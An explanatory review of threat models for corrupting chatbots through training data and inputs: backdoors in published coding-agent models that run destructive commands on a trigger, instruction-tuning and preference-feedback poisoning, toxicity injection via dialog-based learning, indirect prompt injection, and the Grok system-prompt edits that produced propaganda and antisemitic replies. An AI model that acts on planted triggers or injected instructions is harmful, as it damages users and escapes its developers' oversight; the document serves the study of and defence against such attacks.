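# Threat models for manipulating chatbot outputs through training data and user inputs

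## What must an attacker control to change what a chatbot says?

Current chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models of text, and nobody writes their answers in advance. Each answer depends on the text the model learned from and the text it is given at that moment, and people other than the chatbot's developers write much of both. An attacker who wants a chatbot to insult its users, promote a product or repeat a falsehood can try to change either.

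In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and had it learn from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, Tay repeated the abuse, and Microsoft quickly took it down. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a real case of the attack it studies in the laboratory. Many experiments have followed, but their results are hard to compare because some assume an attacker who trains the model and others assume one who can only type into a chat window. Security researchers therefore begin with a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, against which they judge an attack or a defence.

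### How developers make a chatbot

Developers train chatbots in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates these stages with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in a huge quantity of raw internet text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of good answers. In *preference tuning*, the last stage, people rate or compare answers, and developers train the model towards the higher-rated answers and away from the lower-rated ones.

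Fine-tuning data for a chatbot consists of pairs. The context $x$ is the last few turns of a conversation, and the response $y$ is the turn that follows. Training tries to make the following quantity, the log-likelihood, as large as possible (the formula is that of Weeks and colleagues, with the letters changed):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log M_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

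$M_\theta$ is the chatbot, and $\theta$ is the set of its adjustable numbers. The response has $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the probability the chatbot assigns to the right next token, given the context and the response so far. If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the sum is about −2.8. If training raises all three to 0.9, the sum rises to about −0.3, and the chatbot is much more likely to produce exactly that response.

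The sum includes only the tokens of $y$. The context $x$ appears only as a condition, so this objective trains the model in what to say after $x$ but doesn't train it to produce $x$. Pretraining makes no such division: the model learns to predict every token of a web page, so the whole page is in effect $y$.

Preference tuning adds a rating, $f$, to the prompts and responses used in ordinary fine-tuning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write each item of data as a *training record* $(x, y, f)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $f$ is the rating of that response. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, $f$ is +1 or −1. One method they test, KTO, makes upvoted responses more probable and downvoted ones less probable, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. Another, DPO, takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the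 preferred one relative to the rejected one.

Some developers periodically retrain a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users, a practice called *dialog-based learning* (DBL). This is cheaper than collecting new data and keeps the model up to date.

The model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed between training runs, and the chatbot builds its answer token by token from its context. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation and, in many products, documents that the software fetches. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as if it were a command.

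### The same sentence in three places

Suppose somebody wants chatbots to say that wags sleep standing up, a wag being an imaginary animal from the tests of Hillel and colleagues.

If the sentence is in $x$, as a user's message, and the recorded reply is "I don't know of any such animal", training teaches the model to respond to the claim with doubt. If the sentence is in $y$, as the reply to "How do wags sleep?", training raises the probability of every token in it. The retrained model may then repeat the claim to anyone who asks, even months after the attacker has left. A thumbs-down on the same record would have the opposite effect. If the sentence is instead on a web page that the chatbot fetches while answering, $\theta$ does not change. The user who asked may well get the false answer, but a later user whose question doesn't bring up such a page will not.

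In *data poisoning*, an attacker places examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The response field $y$ matters most for what the model learns to say, while the input field $x$ determines when the model says it. An attacker who can write both can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or feature, called the *trigger*. The poisoned records pair the trigger in $x$ with the unwanted response in $y$, and the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The trigger can be something other than a word, such as the current year in *SilentCall* (2026), a study of sabotaged coding assistants. An *indiscriminate attack*, another form of data poisoning, uses no trigger and aims to make the model misbehave on any input.

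An attacker who plants a backdoor also needs someone to supply the trigger later. Weeks and colleagues point out that in a group chat, the attacker can type it. In a private conversation, the victim has to use it unknowingly, so the attacker would pick a phrase that the intended victims are likely to use, such as one tied to a political belief.

### What counts as toxic, and who counts it

Much of the experimental work measures toxicity, which Weeks and colleagues define as any language that harms a user, including profanity, bullying, threats, hate speech and sexual harassment. In *Optimus*, a later paper from the same group at Virginia Tech, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) judge a reply in the context of the last few turns of the conversation. For example, "Yes, all of them" is a fine answer to a question about which shops open on Sunday, but it is vile after a slur about a nationality.

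Weeks and colleagues used a *toxicity classifier*, a model that labels text as toxic or not, because there were too many replies for people to read. Scoring one attack in one setting took five trials, each with 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic test inputs, or 10,000 replies in total. They tested two chatbots, several ways of writing the toxic messages and a range of attack sizes. The *response toxicity rate* (RTR) is the percentage of test inputs to which the chatbot gives a response that the classifier labels toxic.

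The classifier's mistakes affect the measured RTR. Weeks and colleagues tuned theirs to avoid false alarms. Of the texts it flagged, 95.8% really were toxic (its precision), but it caught only 65.9% of the toxic texts (its recall). If both figures held for chatbot replies, a measured RTR of 20% would mean a true rate of about 29%. They may not hold, because the classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments, not conversations. These errors are tolerable when measuring attacks, because they mostly make the attacks look weaker than they are. But developers also use toxicity classifiers to clean training data, and a filter with that recall would let through about a third of the toxic messages.

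A toxicity classifier can't detect false claims, so Hillel and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each open-ended answer contained the planted claim. They checked samples of its judgments by hand.

### Goal, knowledge, budget and victim

An attacker usually wants more than the unwanted words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), for example, also requires the attack to stay covert, so the model must keep its usual behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent. Such an attack is harder to carry out than wrecking the model, and more worrying because ordinary testing will not detect it.

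Vassilev and colleagues use the standard scale to classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the chatbot's answers, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere in between. An *adaptive attacker* knows that a defence is in place and shapes the attack to get past it. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box, which can mislead, because an attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing anything about the model's internals. For example, someone might guess that a developer filters out swear words and misspell them to get past the filter.

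Researchers measure the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs in different units. Weeks and colleagues use the *injection rate*, the share of training conversations in which the attacker placed at least one toxic message. The same rate can cover different amounts of poison, because the malicious user was toxic at every available turn of a chosen conversation in their indiscriminate attack but at only some turns in their backdoor attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* counts poisoned examples instead. One per cent of 24,000 conversations is 240, and one per cent of 24 million is 240,000, so an attack becomes impractical as datasets grow if it needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples.

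Threat models sometimes leave out who gets hurt. Weeks and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies of chatbot toxicity, which searched for queries that provoke a toxic reply. The person who types such a query also receives the reply, so it is unclear how this harms ordinary users. The objection is stronger for insults than for output that the user can use against somebody else, such as a false story to publish.

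### Which fields can each attacker write?

Threat models differ most in what the attacker can access, and a simple way to compare them is by which parts of a training record the attacker controls. An attacker with *output control* writes the responses $y$ that the model is trained to produce. An attacker with *input-only control* chooses the prompts, and perhaps the ratings, but the model or someone else writes the responses.

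An attacker who publishes the model has the most control. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, and other people download it because of its benchmark scores. The publisher in *SilentCall* controls the data, the training procedure and the design of any rewards, but not where the victim runs the model, what users ask it or how the victim monitors it. *Kerkoporta* (2026), also about coding agents, likewise assumes an attacker who fine-tunes a model and distributes it. A defence that cleans training data does not help against such attackers. *Optimus* is a defence of that type, and Cheruvu and colleagues state explicitly that it assumes the base model is trustworthy and only the fine-tuning data is not.

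People who write fine-tuning data control $x$ and $y$ in the records they supply. They may be people who share ready-made datasets online or outside contractors, and an attacker could get hired as one of those contractors. Even without an attacker, a developer who collects conversations from Reddit will pick up toxic ones.

In dialog-based learning, users write the output $y$ that the chatbot is trained to produce, but they control only part of the context $x$. Developers train on the users' turns and leave out the chatbot's own, because a model fine-tuned on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. The context for each user message is the conversation before it, part of which was written by the chatbot and sometimes by other people.

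When users rate responses, they choose the prompt $x$ and the feedback $f$, but the model writes the response $y$. Providers have regarded such feedback as low-risk partly because users don't write $y$ themselves. Hillel and colleagues dispute this view, using prompts that coax the model into producing the $y$ they want. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the same route, in which users draw out undesirable answers, reward them with a thumbs-up and shift the model over time without breaking into the company's systems.

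*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only publish on the web, as anyone can. The attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect, so any influence depends on chance. However, developers have released some of their filtering tools, so the attacker can improve the odds by testing a text on them before posting it.

The last two attackers in the table below do not alter the training data. One is the user who types a clever prompt. The other writes a page, file or message with hidden instructions that the chatbot reads while serving someone else. This is called *indirect prompt injection*.

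| Attacker | Fields of the training record they write | What else they control | Whom they can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model publisher | $x$, $y$ and $f$ | Training procedure and finished model | Anyone who runs the model, and their users |
| Writer of fine-tuning data | $x$ and $y$ in the records supplied | Nothing | All users of the resulting chatbot |
| Chatting user, under dialog-based learning | $y$ and part of $x$ | Nothing | All users after the next retraining |
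| Rating user | $x$ and $f$ | Some influence on $y$, through the prompt | All users after the next update |
| Web poster | Page text, all of it a target for prediction, if a developer collects it | Nothing | Users of any model trained on the page |
| User at answering time | None | The current prompt | Others in a group chat, or people on whom the user turns the output |
| Outsider whose text the chatbot reads | None | A page, file or message in the context | The user whom the chatbot is serving |

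### How official taxonomies divide the same ground

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They list four capabilities. The publisher has model control, which is the ability to alter the model's parameters. Everyone from the contractor to the web poster has training data control, and any user has query access. Resource control is the ability to change documents that the system reads as it runs.

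Attackers' four goals are disrupting the service (availability), making its output serve their purpose (integrity), extracting private information, and enabling misuse by getting around the owner's restrictions. A toxic reply is an integrity violation if an outsider planted it, but misuse if the user worked to get it.

Training data control is too broad a category to separate the attackers in the table, because it covers both a contractor who writes $y$ and a user who can only rate what the model wrote. The NIST taxonomy makes a finer distinction in its half on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), where "label limit" means that the attacker cannot set the labels of the training examples. A classifier's label corresponds roughly to a chatbot's $y$. The list for generative AI has no such entry, although the user who can only rate outputs comes close to that case.

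Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, split a system's life into a learning phase and an answering phase, and give each attacker a set of flags for what that attacker can see or inject. In their comparison of attacks, users and third parties have effects that last only one session, while all persistent attacks come from the supply chain. A user whose messages or ratings are used in the next training run fits neither description well.

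Researchers also use the same terms differently. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up little of the data. They note that some researchers use "poisoning" only for attacks that change the training data, while others include attacks in which the attacker runs the training, which Fendley and colleagues call "model poisoning". They use "persistence" to mean that an attack survives further training or defences, a stricter test than that of Villa and colleagues, who use it to mean that an attack outlasts a session.

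NIST is revising its taxonomy. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on 9 November 2026 and still organizes attacks by life-cycle stage, goal, capability and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on agentic systems, which are models that take actions as well as write text, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

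## What can attackers do when they run the training or write its answers?

A model's publisher controls all of its training. A contractor who slips prompt-and-response pairs into another developer's fine-tuning set controls only those pairs. An employee who edits a live chatbot's system prompt changes neither the data nor the model, but the edit reaches every user of that chatbot at once. Each gets past a different set of defences.

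### Training a model and giving it away

In *Kerkoporta*, a November 2026 study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for coding work and uploads the result. This attacker controls the data and the training, and also knows the popular harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent and carry out its commands. That knowledge is easy to get because anyone who runs a harness with a model on their own computer can read everything the harness sends to the model.

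As in *SilentCall*, the attacker loses control on publication and can't fix a backdoor that misfires after that. So the backdoor has to stay dormant in ordinary use, work in harnesses the attacker never trained it for, and activate when the agent reads something containing the trigger.

The planted behaviour in *Kerkoporta* is a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's working folder, rather than a toxic reply. A publisher who wanted toxic replies would have the same powers and limits but probably an easier job, since the study concludes that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chat models.

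The researchers started with about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks. They poisoned some of them by putting the trigger in the text the agent reads and the harmful command in the agent's next turn. For each poisoned example, they added a matching one with no trigger, in which the agent does the task normally. The model therefore learns to associate the command with the trigger and not with the surrounding context. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, then repaired some of the damage to its ordinary coding ability.

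The tests of this attack used two small models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and five software projects that were not in the training data. With about 1,200 poisoned examples, the trigger set off a working attack in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the command. With 600 examples, it did so in 33% to 63% of trials. With 240 or fewer, the attack never worked on these projects, though only one command was tested at that level. There were almost no false alarms.

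At the highest setting, the attacker supplied half of the final training set, a quarter as poisoned examples and a quarter as their twins. The attacker also chose which turns of each example the model would learn from, and ran the reinforcement learning afterwards. A contractor who supplies one per cent of somebody else's data cannot do any of this.

Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports, from 42.9% to 38.1%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 40.9%, and on a second test the model ended up ahead of the original. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, mostly because more runs hit the time limit. *Kerkoporta* reports that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the loss, which is a fair description of the smaller model but not the larger one. A buyer who compared the larger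 model with its original would have seen a seven-point drop, but nothing to suggest a backdoor.

The researchers also made a version that activates only if the harness offers one particular tool. The larger model gave the harmful command in 95% of triggered trials with the tool present and in none without it. A buyer who tested that model in a harness without the tool would see nothing wrong, even if they found the trigger by chance.

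The buyer has no training data to filter. After attackers uploaded model files that run malicious code when loaded, public model hubs added scanners and a safer file format. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these measures address only loading and don't check the model's behaviour.

A publisher may be able to manipulate a model's answers without training it. Many models come with a chat template, a short piece of code that puts a conversation into the model's input format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes altered templates that make an otherwise untouched model give plausible but wrong answers. These templates passed the automated security scans of the largest model hub.

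That leaves the buyer with provenance, meaning evidence of who made the model and whether anyone has altered it since. Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, few publishers use it and platforms share no common standard. A malicious publisher can also sign a malicious model, so the buyer still needs a reason to trust the signer, or else has to test the finished model without knowing the trigger. *Kerkoporta* also recommends giving agents few permissions, which limits the damage a command can do but wouldn't stop a planted insult or falsehood from reaching the reader.

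### Adding finished answers to someone else's data

A contractor who writes training answers but has no say in the rest of the training can still make a model misjudge texts that contain a chosen phrase. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on roughly 5,000 examples of text classification and added 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was a negative text that mentioned James Bond, labeled as positive. The researchers then inserted "James Bond" into negative texts from 13 tasks that the models had not trained on. A model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not drop. Other phrases worked about as well, even "this talentless actor".

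Poisoning can work even when every answer is correct. In a second version of the attack, every example was a positive text about James Bond with the correct label, so a reviewer who checked each answer, the most natural check on bought data, would have found no mistakes. This version was somewhat less effective than the first, with an error rate of 55.6% from 100 examples and 77.6% from 400.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make models fail at tasks such as summarizing and rewriting questions. They trained the models to answer any input containing the trigger with only the trigger phrase. The models didn't learn this very precisely, but they did stop working on triggered inputs, where their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model.

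These were classifiers and small instruction-following models from before the current generation. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on 12 newer open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacker can only insert pairs into a fine-tuning set, with no access to the base model, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the system prompt. The attacker was allowed 10 poisoned pairs alongside 1,000 clean ones.

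The attack aimed to make a model include a chosen word in its writing whenever it did a certain task, such as composing a poem from a title. The task itself triggered the behaviour, so the attack needed no trigger phrase. The planted words were years, animals, places and people's names. They were harmless stand-ins for a brand or a slogan, so a toxicity filter would not have caught them. Another language model wrote the poisoned poems, and a third rated how naturally the word fitted in.

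The planted word appeared in 38.8% of poems on average across all models and all 16 versions of the attack. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and peaked at 91.5%. On unrelated tasks, the word appeared less than 0.5% of the time, and scores on standard tests changed by about one point.

The content of the ten examples mattered far more than the size of the model. When the attacker wanted one fixed word, using it five times in each poem instead of once raised the success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. Longer texts were harder to poison. The models could also learn a category. After seeing seven different years in the poisoned poems, they produced 39 on average, most of them new. With celebrities' names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Wan and colleagues had worried that larger models were easier to poison because they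 saw this in their sentiment experiments, though not when they tried to break other tasks. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and how easily it was poisoned.

*PoisonForge* made the attack easier by taking its 1,000 clean examples from other tasks, so the ten poisoned poems were the only poems in the training set. A developer whose data already included a few hundred clean poems would presumably be harder to attack. Success also depended on the task, with average rates falling to 22.0% and 12.3% for two kinds of story-writing. In the fixed-word version, the planted word appeared in capitals, which a person reading the data might well notice.

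Unlike the buyer of a finished model, this developer has control of both the data and the training, and so has more options. One is to look for examples with a high *loss*. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so it is high when the model assigns a low probability to the response, as it tends to do for wrongly labelled examples. Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly, ranked the data by loss and removed the top 6.3%, which contained half of the poison. After retraining, the error rate on triggered texts fell to 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by three points.

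The filtering has to happen at the right time. After two passes through the data the poison stood out, but after six the model had learned it too, and the researchers would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to catch the same half of the poison. Because poison takes longer to learn than clean data, stopping training early is also a defence. Stopping after two passes instead of ten cut the error rate from 92.8% to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy.

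Some of Sun and colleagues' comparisons bear on defence, although the study wasn't designed to test it. Most of their models used LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, but only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They attribute this to full fine-tuning diluting the poison. However, the full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate one-tenth as large, so each step changed the model less. Wan and colleagues found that a tenfold cut in the learning rate alone reduced their attack's success rate from 92.8% to 29.9%, so the choice of method may explain less of the difference than Sun and colleagues suggest.

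In a cleaner comparison, Sun and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompt as well as the response. Average attack success fell from 38.6% to 17.7%, because the planted words made up a smaller part of what the model was learning. The attacker did not try to adapt in any of these tests.

### Editing a live chatbot's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt. For much of that day, Grok brought up unfounded claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball salaries and the renaming of a streaming service. It also raised the subject when a computer scientist sent it a photograph from a dog show.

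xAI said an unauthorized change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated company policy. Newsday (2025), in an Associated Press report, attributed the edit to an xAI employee. The company already had a review process for such changes, and whoever made this one got around it. Something similar had happened in February, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee acting alone, and said the company reversed the change once users pointed it out, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts.

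Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported for Reuters that after the May incident xAI promised to make its review stricter, publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's explanation this time involved no rogue employee. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said a software update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. It tested parts of the instructions separately and traced the trouble to three passages. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of the post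 it was answering and to reply like a human. Faced with extremist posts, Grok matched them. The company later told members of Congress that the fault did not lie in the underlying language model, according to Jewish Insider.

By that account, the July incident was an accident, so it is a poor example of an attack, but it shows how much a few well-placed sentences can change a chatbot's output. The result required both xAI's instructions, which made Grok imitate its users, and hateful posts from some of those users.

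In a more controlled test, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without those instructions gave more neutral answers.

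Cleaning the training data or inspecting the model would not have caught any of this, because the data and the model were unchanged. The relevant checks are reviewing who edits the prompt, monitoring the answers, and publishing the prompt so that outsiders can see the edits. Publication partly worked. Over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and because the prompt was public, journalists could connect it with the change in Grok's answers. Fortune (2025) was reporting on the new instructions by the morning of 8 July. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the "not afraid to offend" line, which xAI later blamed, was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating that record by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

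Internal review protects the company from its employees, but it doesn't protect users when the owner wants the answers to lean a certain way, because that edit is authorized. Only outside scrutiny helps then, and in November 2025 most large developers did not allow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

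### Is this attacker too strong to be interesting?

A sceptic might say that none of this is surprising, because anyone who can train a model or write its instructions can make it say anything. On this view, an experiment that assumes such access has already assumed most of its result.

The usual reply is that this access is ordinary, since developers routinely build on models and datasets that strangers have uploaded. The work also takes little money or time. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* lists cases in which safety training was stripped from an open-weight model for less than $200, or in about an hour on one graphics processor with 100 malicious examples. Ten examples were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI never released for download but let customers fine-tune. A customer who does this alters only a private copy, so other people are at risk only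 if the customer then gives them access to the altered chatbot.

The reply is convincing about attackers' access but less convincing about what they have done with it. The malicious uploads that *Model-as-a-Trojan* and the survey cite from public hubs were files that ran code when loaded, not models with planted opinions or insults. These uploads show that attackers use the hubs and that people download from strangers, but not that anyone has yet spread a poisoned chatbot this way, although a well-made one would be hard to spot. The Grok edits did happen, to a chatbot with a very large audience, and they required no machine learning.

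The sceptic's point also applies to anyone who quotes these success rates without their assumptions. The attacker in *Kerkoporta* made half of the training set, and the one in *PoisonForge* wrote finished answers to a task that no other example covered.

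## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' messages?

When a developer trains a chatbot on its conversations with users, strangers can write training data just by talking to it. They don't need to work for a data supplier or get anyone to download something they made. Microsoft's Tay is the usual example, although the public record doesn't show that training caused its failure.

### What Microsoft said about Tay

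Microsoft's chatbot Tay was online for only 16 hours in March 2016. Microsoft built it for research on "conversational training" and promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was repeating racially and politically charged messages, and it soon began producing its own. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. But the BBC's Dave Lee pointed out in *Tay* that the apology did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was.

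If Tay merely echoed what people sent it, its parameters didn't change. It may instead have stored users' remarks and reused them in other conversations, in which case the weak point was a memory that strangers could write to. Tay is a case of data poisoning only if Microsoft was retraining the model on users' messages during those 16 hours. The promise on the website doesn't show whether this happened, because it also mentioned a more personalized experience, which could mean storing notes on each user.

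Later accounts are more definite. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) classifies Tay as a case of data poisoning, alongside troll farms that fill the web with false content. In the slides for their conference talk, Weeks and colleagues state flatly that the incident resulted from dialog-based learning. In their paper, they classify it as an indiscriminate attack, probably carried out by hand, but they cite Microsoft's apology as their source and acknowledge that little technical information became public. Tay is good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot as soon as it appears, but weak evidence of how many abusive messages it takes to retrain one.

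### Who trains on conversations now

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on conversations with users who haven't opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for business customers, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google trains generative models on Gemini chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Microsoft may train on Copilot conversations but lets users opt out.

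Until its terms changed on 25 September 2025, Anthropic trained on chats with Claude only if the user had opted in. It now trains on them unless the user opts out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, but not commercial customers. Anthropic also extended the time it keeps new chats from users who allow training, from 30 days to five years, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). An abusive conversation could therefore enter a training set long after it took place.

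Opt-outs protect users' privacy, but they don't keep out attackers, who want their messages included. They may even help attackers slightly by removing ordinary conversations from the training data. If 10 conversations in 1,000 are malicious and half of the ordinary users opt out, the malicious share rises from 1% to about 2%. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.

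How a company uses the conversations it collects is what matters to an attacker. Google explains this most clearly. Its human reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. In these records, the reviewer writes the response $y$ and the user supplies only the context $x$.

Microsoft's models can learn from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and can pick up colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations, according to the company's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. Picking up phrases sounds closer to learning from users' own words, though there are several ways to do it. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety to train the models it uses to enforce its rules, according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, so abuse aimed at Claude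 might become an example for an abuse detector. OpenAI removes hate speech from the web pages it collects, but its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes no such filter for conversations, though the company may have one.

The companies wrote these documents for people worried about privacy. Apart from Google's account of its reviewers, they contain little about which turns of a conversation a model learns to produce. In the dialog-based learning that researchers have studied, the model learns to produce the user's turns.

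### How a user's message becomes the target

Weeks and colleagues built their pipeline on a design that Braden Hancock and colleagues proposed in 2019. The developer releases a chatbot, saves its conversations and splits each one into pairs. The response $y$ in each pair is a single message, and the context $x$ is the three messages before it. The developer throws away every pair in which the chatbot wrote the response, fine-tunes the chatbot on the rest, releases the new version and repeats the process.

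Suppose a user says that she lives by the sea, the chatbot asks whether she swims, and she calls it a useless machine. The pipeline turns this into a record with the friendly exchange as $x$ and the insult as $y$. Training on that record raises the probability that the chatbot will insult someone making small talk. If the chatbot apologises, the pipeline never uses the apology as a target, only as context for the user's next message. If she insults the chatbot again, training on the next record makes it more likely to answer an insult and an apology with another insult.

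The developer discards the chatbot's turns, so users write every target in the training set. If the developer kept those turns, they would make up half of the targets, and an attacker's share would fall by half.

The attacker has less control over the context. In a two-person conversation, two of the three messages before a user's message come from the chatbot, so the attacker writes $y$ and a third of $x$. Hancock's design also includes a filter that keeps only good-quality responses. Weeks and colleagues left it out for simplicity, because their chatbots conversed well enough without it.

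### An attack by simulated users

Testing this on real people would have meant exposing them to abuse, so Weeks and colleagues had chatbots play the users. They attacked two models, both tiny by current standards. They made the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning BART, a 140-million-parameter language model, on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a Facebook AI chatbot further trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

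A larger BlenderBot, with a billion parameters, played the ordinary users who talked to DD-BART. The researchers' graphics cards had too little memory to do the same with the BlenderBot victim, so a second copy of that 400-million-parameter model played its users. Each conversation opened with a line from PersonaChat, a collection of polite small talk, and ran for ten turns, five of them the user's. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each victim, which gave 120,000 training pairs, and each of the five trials used a random 60,000 of them.

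In the attack without a trigger, a malicious program sent an abusive message at each of its turns in a chosen conversation. The injection rate, or the share of conversations chosen, ranged from 1% to 40%.

The researchers compared three sources of abuse. The simplest was a stock of 1,351 abusive tweets, which the program sent at random, regardless of what the chatbot had said. The second was a toxic chatbot that they trained on 249,000 pairs of abusive Reddit comments. Even after this training, only 40% of its replies to polite messages were abusive, so they had to generate several candidates each time and pick the most toxic. The third was GPT-J, a general-purpose model with six billion parameters, which they steered with an instruction and one example instead of training it.

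### Abuse without a trigger

The purpose-built toxic chatbot did the most damage overall. The table shows each victim's response toxicity rate (RTR) after retraining, separately for polite and toxic test messages.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
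| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 5% | 0.58% | 20.74% | 1.14% | 17.24% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 20% | 12.22% | 52.90% | 5.60% | 34.18% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 42.88% |

At an injection rate of 30%, someone making polite conversation would get a toxic reply more than one time in five from DD-BART and about one time in thirteen from BlenderBot. Both chatbots were far more likely to give toxic replies to toxic messages than to polite ones. Even at an injection rate of 5%, they gave toxic replies to about a fifth of the toxic messages and almost none of the polite ones.

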